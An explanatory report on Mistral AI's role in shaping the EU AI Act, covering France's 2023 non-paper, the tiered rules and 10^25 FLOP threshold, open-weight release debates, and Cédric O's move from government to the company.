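# Mistral AI's influence on the EU AI Act and French AI diplomacy

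## What is Mistral AI, and why does it object to rules on AI models?

Mistral AI is a company in Paris that trains large AI models and publishes many of them for anyone to download. In late 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, Mistral opposed binding rules on the models themselves. The French government adopted much of its position. The company has since grown many times over, but it still argues that regulation mostly helps its larger American rivals.

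### The company and its open models

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral on 28 April 2023, and Mensch became chief executive. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a committee of France's lower house, the National Assembly, that was investigating the country's digital dependencies. According to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the founders' time at the big American companies had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming, and they set out to counter it. They began with about fifteen people, most of them researchers, in France and England.

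Mistral entered a market that larger firms already held by publishing the weights of its models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they determine how a model turns an input into an output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. Publishing the weights lets others run the model on their own machines and modify it. Mensch described this to the committee as a way to decentralise the market and displace the established players. It falls short of open source in the strict sense because almost none of the companies that publish weights, Mistral included, also publish their training data, as Goldman (2025) points out in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*.

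Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for the digital economy and a confidant of President Emmanuel Macron, advises Mistral and has the title of co-founder. He publicly opposed the rules on AI models in 2023, and his move from the ministry to the start-up became a separate controversy.

Mistral sells mainly to companies and public bodies. It hosts models and charges by the volume of text they process, and it installs its software on customers' own machines for a licence fee. By May 2026 it had 1,000 employees and made about three quarters of its revenue in Europe. Its customers included BNP Paribas, Stellantis and the French public employment service. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of over €21 billion, almost double its valuation a year earlier, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde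 mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*.

Mistral's models trail the best. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, compares the company's newest flagship with its competitors on an independent index of general ability. Large 4 scores 26 points, while the strongest Chinese open models score 32 and the leading closed models from Google and Anthropic score 59 and 58. These scores give little support to Mensch's claim, made on French radio on 8 October 2026, that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026).

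Not every Mistral model is open. In 2024 the company released several closed models and offered them on Microsoft's cloud, which led critics to accuse it of abandoning its principles. It also did not publish the weights of Medium 3, released in May 2025. Its recent general-purpose models are mostly open again. Red Hot Cyber's *Mistral AI Unveils Powerful Open Source Models for Advanced AI Applications* (2025) lists Large 3, released in December 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the weights of Medium 3.5 as public under a modified MIT licence.

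Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. Anyone may use, modify and share them, but a business that sells hosted access to AI models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. This exception protects Mistral's hosting business from cloud companies that would otherwise resell its work. Mistral is also preparing a version of Large 4 for security testing, which it will give only to vetted partners.

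### Models, uses and the making of an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each decide on their amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve the result. In the Council, most laws need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Three large states can therefore block a text if a fourth joins them.

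The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it around applications, so software that ranks job applicants would face heavy duties and a spam filter almost none. Models then appeared that could do both jobs and thousands of others. Kersti Kaljulaid (2023), a former president of Estonia, defined these foundation models for a general audience in *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* as general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that other people can apply to many tasks. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to its position in late 2022, and Parliament went further in June 2023 by adding duties for developers of foundation models.

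Mistral accepted rules on how AI is used but objected to rules on the models themselves. Suppose a bank uses a loan-screening tool built on a downloaded model. A rule on uses requires the bank, and anyone who sold it the tool, to check that the tool treats applicants fairly. A rule on models requires the model's developer to document and test the model before it knows about the bank.

### The argument and the replies

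Mistral's case, pieced together from its statements between 2023 and 2026, has four premises:

1. Harm arises when somebody uses a model, so the law should address uses.
2. A model is a general tool, like an engine or a programming language, and the law does not regulate such tools apart from their uses.
3. Compliance has fixed costs, which large firms absorb easily and small ones do not.
4. Open weights spread power beyond a few companies and let outsiders inspect the technology.

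Mensch compared language models to tools in November 2023, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced without comment on a blog (Willison, 2023). "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, yet governments ban malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate C. In his view, a language model is a more abstract way of programming a computer, and nothing in its behaviour justifies different legal treatment.

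The engine is a poor example, since the EU does regulate engines. It sets emission limits for engines used in diggers and generators, and a manufacturer needs approval for an engine type before selling it, whoever runs the machine. Lawmakers regulate the engine itself because the pollution depends heavily on its design, and the builder of the digger can do little to reduce it.

The programming language C is a better comparison, but it fails because C doesn't supply any knowledge of how to attack a computer. Someone writing malware in C has to bring that knowledge, whereas a model may provide it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made this argument at the time. Its paper *Protect the EU AI Act* said that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. It likened the claim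 that a model is only a tool to the slogan that guns don't kill people, and answered that limits on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage even when dangerous people get hold of it. The institute offered no measurements of how much help the models of 2023 actually gave, so Mensch had room to doubt that point, but if a model can give such help, it has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it.

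Many harms do arise from how a model is used, and Mistral's critics mostly accepted this. The institute agreed that companies which build applications must deal with the risks of their particular use. But it objected that they cannot deal with every risk themselves, because a bias in the training data will show up in the product whatever the application developer does, and an unreliable model makes everything built on it unreliable. Kaljulaid argued that exempting models would move legal and financial burdens onto start-ups with neither the ability nor the resources to change the underlying model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small businesses, wanted rules on foundation models for this reason.

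The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made the same point in economic terms in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Under a standard principle in the economics of law, the duty to prevent a harm falls on whoever can do so most cheaply. Correcting a fault once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand applications.

Mistral can partly answer this objection in a way that a closed developer can't, because customers who have a model's weights can retrain it. A large bank might do that, but a ten-person company probably can't, and neither can examine training data that Mistral has not published. The objection therefore remains strong, and it is a reason not to exempt models even if most harm happens in use.

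The argument from cost is more serious. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that in technology, more than elsewhere, regulation favours the big companies, because only a solid firm can carry the extra expense. The AI Act comes on top of laws on data protection and copyright that cover overlapping ground in different words, and each member state has its own authority to enforce them. New rules also start a contest over how to apply them, and American companies, with far more lobbyists in Brussels, win it. (Mistral's own lobbying had done rather well in 2023.)

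Mensch also told the committee that Mistral employs five people, half a percent of its staff, to handle compliance with all of these laws. He conceded that the company can bear this but said the real victim is the entrepreneur who has not started yet. Hacker gave a similar figure in 2023, citing a study that put the expected cost of compliance at roughly 1 percent of total development costs for a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat below the largest of the day. Neither figure is evidence that rules on models would have crushed Mistral.

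Open Future, a group that campaigns for open-source development, agreed in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) that independent developers could never meet the duties in Parliament's version of the AI Act. It still wanted binding rules, but proposed grading them. Every developer of a foundation model would have to document it, which well-run open projects already do, and only companies that deploy models at scale would face the more demanding requirements. Open Future worked out the proposal with Hugging Face and GitHub, two platforms at the centre of open development.

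Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, illustrates the benefits and risks of openness. The company published it in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it was small enough to run on a single graphics card. Students, start-ups and researchers could work with a capable model without asking anyone's permission. Mistral also wrote in the model card, the document that accompanies a release, that the model had no moderation mechanisms, and it looked to the community for help with guardrails. Companies that wanted filters had to add their own, and anyone could use the model without them.

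Three months later Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which by Hacker's account rivalled or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on many tests. Writing on Verfassungsblog that week, Hacker accepted that open models counter monopoly and make the field more diverse. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety training quite easily, and people sometimes do so by accident. Hacker thought that above a certain level of ability the danger outweighs the benefit, and that the law should then allow only hosted access, where the provider can watch for abuse. Hacker proposed setting the limit at models on the level of GPT-3.5, or 10^23 operations of training. That limit would have blocked Mixtral's open release, and with it much of the competition that Hacker valued.

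The line was too low, but wherever it is drawn, a company can't undo the publication of a model's weights. A company that hosts its model can repair a fault for every user at once or cut off a customer who misuses it. After it publishes the weights, it can do neither. Mistral intends to tighten Large 4's safeguards over the coming months, but Cornelißen notes that people who run the model themselves will get the improvements only if they install a new version. An attacker has no reason to install it. Mistral's argument about scrutiny doesn't answer this objection, because inspection may reveal a dangerous ability but can't remove it from the copies people already have.

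### Cyber risk and the armed forces

In 2023 the dispute was largely about future models. By Mensch's hearing on 12 May 2026, the models' ability to break into computers had become a practical matter. The committee's president, Philippe Latombe, asked Mensch about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with a reputation for finding security flaws in software. He asked whether Mensch had been able to try it and whether it was as powerful as people said.

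Mensch did not say whether he had tried it. He told the Assemblée nationale that one of Mistral's American competitors was very good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). He said models' ability to find and exploit flaws had been rising linearly and predictably for six months, at every company at once. Mistral's own models, he said, could find all the vulnerabilities that people had credited Mythos with finding. He concluded that, to protect its sovereignty, France could not let an American model scan its army's code.

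Finding a flaw again is easier than finding it first, because the tester already knows which program to search and what counts as success. It also differs from carrying out an attack, which takes many steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests more directly whether models can carry out attacks. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network, which had no active defenders. It succeeded in only some of its attempts.

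So the warnings were based on a real but unreliable ability. The result concerns an American model and does not show how well Mistral's would do. Even if Mistral's models can find every flaw that Mythos found, that would not show that they could carry out such an attack.

Mistral's own conduct that autumn was more cautious than its chief executive's testimony. When Mistral presented Large 4 on 6 October, it held back the weights until the end of the month so that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities could test the model for dangerous behaviour. On releasing them, Mistral reported that the model scored 51 percent on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, behind two Chinese open models at 56 and 57, which fits Mensch's claim that many developers are advancing together. But Antipov (2026) reports in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать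 для атак* that the company also disclosed that Large 4 might help people carry out real attacks, although the model had refused attempts against live targets while Mistral was monitoring requests. This warning was milder than the one from a rival that Mistral had dismissed five months earlier.

It still published the weights, arguing that this helps defenders. They often have to reproduce a flaw to prove it exists, and several leading closed models score near zero on a test of this because they refuse the task. A security team that depends on a foreign provider could also lose access in the middle of an incident. These are real advantages for defenders, who get them in full only from a model they run themselves. The protection against attackers is weaker. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6 percent on malicious cyber requests, the best among the open models it compared, but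 that figure is for Large 4 as released, and Hacker's point from 2023 still applies to anyone who retrains it.

Mensch took the opposite position on military use from Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the American defence department over limits on the use of its models. Mistral works with the French ministry of the armed forces and with allies of France, under export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Mensch told the committee that Mistral claims no say over how the armed forces ultimately use its products, because they have a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He said the company's duty is to advise them on how the tools work and how far to trust them. He also argued that France needs AI in autonomous weapons to deter an opponent such as Russia, which already uses AI heavily in its drones.

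This is consistent with Mensch's 2023 argument that the developer supplies a general tool and public authorities govern its use. In military use, though, the authority that governs the tool's use is also the customer, and the AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes.

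## What did France and Mistral seek in the AI Act, and what did they get?

France and Mistral wanted an AI Act without binding rules on foundation models. They failed, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 requires much less of most models than the European Parliament had demanded a year earlier.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, added Article 28b, which applied to every provider of a foundation model. Before release, the provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to check its training data for bias, test the model throughout development with the help of independent experts, and write documentation for the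 companies that would build on it. It also had to design the model to save energy, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Fines for a breach could reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

Parliament's rules for foundation models were still lighter than those for high-risk uses. A foundation model did not count as high-risk by default, according to the law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). But the rules made no exception for small developers, and Article 28b expressly covered models under free and open-source licences, although Parliament exempted some open-source components elsewhere in the law. Mistral, which was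 seven weeks old and had not released a model, would have had the same duties as Google.

### The tiered approach and the walkout

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. Its compromise with Parliament was a tiered approach that set stricter duties for the most powerful foundation models. The negotiators seemed close to agreeing on it at the trilogue of 24 October, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023).

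This seemed to suit Mistral, because its only public model was small and the most powerful models were American. But Mistral intended to build large models, so it could expect to reach the upper tier itself.

On 9 November, some governments spoke against any regulation of foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. The next day, Parliament's negotiators met the Spanish presidency for technical talks on those models. They walked out because the presidency no longer had a clear mandate, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. A few days later, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on leaving the room he would have put the chance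 of a deal at "maybe 0% or 10%".

The European Parliament election due in June 2024 strengthened the position of governments that objected to the text. A law still unfinished by then would have passed to new negotiators, so Parliament had more to lose from delay than those governments did.

France and Germany argued that domestic companies such as Mistral would suffer under the proposed rules. Germany also had a company to protect, Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer that sold language models to businesses and public authorities. On 6 November it had announced a funding round of about half a billion dollars, with backers including Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz. Like Mistral, it lobbied against rules on models. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued more generally that the EU should regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to compete in the top league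 of AI.

Italy's motive is harder to identify, because it had no developer of similar standing. Its industry minister, Adolfo Urso, had hosted his French and German colleagues in Rome on 30 October to coordinate AI industrial policy, and Italy's position seems to have come from that cooperation. The government may also have hoped for cheaper models for Italy's many small manufacturers, although models that came with documentation would have served them better.

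### What the three governments proposed

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself". Mensch had made the same argument two days earlier, in the statement comparing a model to an engine (reproduced in Willison, 2023). Mistral did not necessarily supply the idea, since the Commission had built its original 2021 proposal around applications.

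The governments called their alternative mandatory self-regulation. It would have worked in four steps:

1. Each developer publishes a model card for every foundation model. The card describes what the model can do and where it fails, with details such as the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
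2. Developers follow codes of conduct, which could draw on the principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI.
3. A governance body helps to write guidelines and may check the cards. Companies can report a developer that breaks the code, and the authority publishes suspected violations where transparency requires it.
4. Nobody pays a fine at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency requirements during an observation period and do not correct the breaches, the EU may set up a system of sanctions, after analysing the failures and assessing the impact.

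Only the model card would have been compulsory. Developers would have had to report their safety tests, but their models would not have had to pass them, so a developer could have complied by accurately describing a dangerous model.

The last step was weaker than an ordinary grace period, under which the fines are already in law and begin on a known date. Instead, the EU would first have had to observe a pattern of breaches, study it and then create the penalties, probably through new legislation. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to publication, so a developer could have ignored the code for a long time with little consequence beyond bad publicity.

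The governments also rejected any two-tier approach, such as an earlier idea to bind only the major providers, mostly American, to a code of conduct. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the three feared customers would then trust smaller European providers less. This worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Mistral's claim that rules mainly help large companies. If customers prefer suppliers that have to meet a standard, being subject to the rules has commercial value for small suppliers too.

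### Parliament's reaction and the December deal

An unnamed parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war," according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had been more conciliatory on 15 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, he said that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the rules out of the law and having a future AI board and the Commission write them later, though Parliament did not want this.

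The three countries had about 47 percent of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law. Table.Media wrote on 21 November that statutory rules on foundation models no longer looked likely to win a majority in the Council. Parliament rejected the non-paper, so neither side could pass its preferred text.

Many outside critics, including the European DIGITAL SME Alliance and Open Future, also wanted binding rules. The researcher Jascha Bareis attacked the three governments in a 2023 Verfassungsblog article and blamed the large technology companies in its title, *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*. The governments said they were protecting those companies' small European rivals. Both can be true, since an exemption for all models would have covered OpenAI and Google as well as Mistral.

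The final trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning, the negotiators had provisional terms on models, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The Commission would keep a list of models that posed a systemic risk, and every provider of general-purpose AI would publish a summary of its training content. This settled the dispute that had nearly ended the talks in November. Police use of AI took longer, and the negotiators did not reach a political deal on the whole law until the night of 8 to 9 December.

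President Macron criticised the AI Act in a speech in Toulouse on 11 December. He said the EU could decide to regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but it would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He added that Britain, France's closest rival in AI, would have no such rules on foundation models.

The deal was still provisional. Meyer (2023) pointed out that same day, in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, that details had yet to emerge and that both Parliament and the governments had to approve the final text. France pressed for changes and looked for allies over the following weeks. Germany announced its support for the deal at the end of January 2024, which left France with no realistic chance of forming a blocking minority, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March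 and the Council on 21 May, and the EU published it on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

### The three texts compared

The Act replaced the term foundation model with general-purpose AI model and kept two tiers, as the Spanish presidency had proposed.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every foundation model | Every foundation model, without tiers | Every general-purpose AI model, with stricter duties for systemic-risk models |
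| Duties | Reduce risks, check data, test with independent experts, document, save energy, register | Publish a model card and follow a code of conduct | All models: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. Systemic-risk models: also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Sanctions | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None at first; possible after repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
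| Open models | Same duties as closed models | No special treatment | Exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk |

Below the systemic-risk tier, the duties concern documentation and copyright. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must provide technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The article sets no minimum level of safety. Parliament had wanted every developer to achieve "appropriate levels" of safety and cybersecurity, but the final Act dropped this requirement for most models. Within days of the deal, Hacker wrote on Verfassungsblog that the Act lacked mandatory basic safety standards.

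Article 55 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) places further duties on developers of systemic-risk models. They must test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against intrusion. This upper tier resembles the list of duties Parliament originally proposed for all developers, but without the energy duties and with more on incidents and security.

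The exemption for open models removes only the two documentation duties. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training content. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Large 3 has such a licence, Apache 2.0. Large 4 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence restricts businesses that sell hosted models.

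A systemic-risk model loses the exemption altogether. For Mistral, therefore, a great deal depends on where the upper tier begins.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A model belongs in the Act's upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Since regulators cannot easily measure capability in advance, the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

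A common approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameter.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. A developer can therefore cross the threshold without making the model larger, just by using more data.

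In December 2023 the threshold probably covered only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini. Mistral was far below it. Mixtral, released two days after the deal, used about 13 billion parameters to process each token, so it would have reached the threshold only after training on some 130 trillion tokens, far more than any developer was then using.

By February 2025, however, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, had estimated that Mistral Large 2 was above the threshold (LexisNexis, 2025). Mistral released the model in July 2024, the month the EU published the Act. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, so by the approximation it would cross the threshold at about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records that Mistral gives no information about its training data, so outsiders have to estimate the actual number.

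So at least one Mistral model is probably above the threshold. Large 4's trillion parameters are not enough to show whether it is, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the approximation counts only the parameters used. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

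A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, sometimes before training has finished, but can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply. Mistral would have a decent argument for a model less capable than the leading ones, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

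France has sought a solution for all providers. In a document dated 20 January 2025, it asked the Commission to review the threshold urgently, before the duties on models began that August, according to MLex. The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to an update. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

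France is right that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper every year. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network is still dangerous even if newer models do it better. A higher threshold would fit the Act's relative definition of capability, but it would also exempt some models that the negotiators in 2023 considered dangerous enough to regulate.

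### What France won and lost

France lost on its main demand. The Act regulates models as well as uses, and it regulates models in two tiers, which the non-paper had expressly opposed.

On sanctions, Mistral did worse than it would have under the Parliament text it had opposed. Article 101 sets a higher maximum fine than Parliament had proposed for foundation models, and it could be harsher for small developers. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30 percent of it, compared with 3 percent for a large company, although the Act also says that fines must be proportionate. Mistral's complaint that regulation favours large companies has a solid basis here.

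The governments got something like their observation period. The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Models already on the market in August 2025, including Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's fines need no further legislation, unlike those in the non-paper.

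The Act also kept the idea of codes. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, and a developer that declines to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The required documentation covers much of what the model cards would have contained. These were real concessions to the non-paper's method, but they are part of a binding law.

Mistral's largest gains were the light duties below the threshold and the exemption for open models, but neither is easy to credit to France. The tiered approach, which already promised lighter rules for most models, was close to agreement on 24 October, before the revolt. The non-paper contained no request for an exemption for open models, and groups such as Open Future had been campaigning for graded rules that open projects could meet. The November campaign may have made Parliament more willing to accept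 a modest lower tier, but the talks were private, and no one can tell from the published texts how much the campaign mattered.

Mensch, the Mistral chief, came to accept the outcome. In a podcast interview with the investment firm Redpoint, he called the rules an "ill-directed burden" but a manageable one, because Mistral already evaluated and documented its models, according to a machine-made summary on TubeGraph. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that by March 2025 Mensch was calling the regulation "in a workable state". Mensch thought it had perhaps come too early and focused too much on technology, but he no longer considered it Europe's biggest problem. He was more concerned about the fragmented European market and the need for European companies to be more ambitious in adopting AI.

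## How did Mistral gain its access, and what did the Microsoft deal change?

Mistral gained access through people the French government already knew, and because it was France's best hope for a competitor to OpenAI. Its deal with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, came too late to affect the text of the AI Act, but it made many legislators in Brussels feel they had been fooled the previous autumn.

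### From the ministry to the start-up

Cédric O was a founding member of En Marche, Macron's political movement, and treasurer of its 2017 presidential campaign, according to a biography published by the Prairie Institute, an AI research institute in Paris. After the election, O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy. He became secretary of state for digital affairs in March 2019 and left the government in May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), which records his hearing before the committee that had questioned Mensch a day earlier.

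For three years after leaving office, a French minister who wants paid work in a company must first ask the HATVP, the authority that checks officials' interests and their moves to private employers. It can block the move or attach conditions. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the authority let O open his consultancy on three main conditions:

- He could not work for or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or advised on as a minister in the previous three years.
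- He could not lobby the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or sell them services, until 20 May 2025.
- He could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him and were still in government, or former ministerial advisers still in public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.

The authority also suggested that he consult it before taking any client or stake in the digital sector, but it did not require this.

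The first condition reflected a criminal offence that also kept O off the board of Atos, a French IT group. His office had given opinions on state subsidies that Atos received in 2021. The HATVP blocked the appointment in its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2023) because it saw a substantial risk that he would commit the offence, which carries up to three years in prison. Mistral raised no such problem, because it did not exist until eleven months after O left office. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, wrote that the HATVP had forbidden O to own shares in tech companies, but the actual condition was much narrower.

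The lobbying ban is more relevant to the AI Act. It covered Bruno Le Maire, economy minister before and after O left, and Élisabeth Borne, labour minister in O's time and prime minister throughout 2023. It didn't cover the EU institutions or mention the president, whom the French constitution treats separately from the government. So O could argue Mistral's case in Brussels and in the press, and probably to Macron in person, without breaking the ban.

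The HATVP attached similar limits to O's later jobs. *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* let him join the strategic council of a private technical school. It came two days before several governments turned against rules on foundation models. *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* let him run an education company in which he would hold 49.5 percent. None of these decisions mentions Mistral.

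According to Corporate Europe Observatory, O's Mistral shares had earned him €23 million, presumably on paper. That would be a little over 1 percent of the company at its December 2023 valuation of about €2 billion.

It is hard to tell whether O kept to the conditions. The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), but that is not a finding against him. In February 2026 the deputy Philippe Latombe raised the case, without naming O, at the confirmation hearing of the authority's president, Jean Maïa. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its own conditions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). That May, HATVP (2026) listed the follow-up of conditions among its areas for improvement. Because monitoring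 was so weak, the lack of a known breach is only weak evidence that O complied.

### Access in Paris and Brussels

Much of what is known about Mistral's meetings comes from three campaign groups that oppose corporate lobbying: Corporate Europe Observatory, the French Observatoire des multinationales and the German LobbyControl. The groups are not neutral, but the meetings are fairly well documented.

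Just over two months after its founding, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, to discuss generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory counted that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Mistral's meeting was unusual because the company had not yet released a model.

Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a measure based on it the next. This is rare first-hand testimony of influence, but Polu was describing Dust's experience and did not mention the AI Act.

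In September 2023 Prime Minister Borne set up a committee to advise the government on generative AI. O and Mensch both got seats, alongside people from Google, Meta, Renault and Dassault Systèmes, when Mistral was less than five months old. Borne was one of the ministers O was not allowed to lobby. Answering her questions on a committee isn't necessarily lobbying, but the seat gave O, a Mistral shareholder, a regular, official channel to her government while it was settling its position on the Act.

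O also worked in public. He initiated an open letter, published on 30 June 2023, with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund La Famiglia had just invested in Mistral. About 150 European companies signed it, claiming that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Much larger companies therefore supported Mistral's argument before France adopted it.

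During government question time, the French centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported. *Portes tournantes*, a report by the Observatoire des multinationales on moves between public office and business, lists O among several former Macron ministers whose new jobs made headlines.

### O's defence in 2026

On 13 May 2026 the committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that O's view of the AI Act had changed when he moved from the government to Mistral. O replied under oath that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota). He added that the provisions he had criticised in public entered the text only in September 2023.

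As a minister in 2022, O told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He said he would accept Europe and the United States having different rules as a result. Corporate Europe Observatory treats his change in position as a complete reversal, but it may not be one, because somebody can want strict rules on how AI is used and none on the models themselves. O still says he wants strict rules on uses. He told the Assemblée nationale that he regretted the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties, although his new company, which makes AI products for children's education, would benefit from the delay.

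Even so, a minister who asks for more regulation and a year later organises a letter against the resulting law has at least changed his emphasis.

O's claim about September 2023 is wrong. France held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, and in May, the month O left office, it circulated draft duties for providers of general-purpose AI. The Council included a version of these in its position that December. Parliament voted for much heavier duties on foundation models on 14 June 2023, and O attacked its text in his own open letter two weeks later. The most charitable reading is that O meant the tiered approach with a compute threshold, which negotiators worked out that autumn, but he had been campaigning against rules on models since June.

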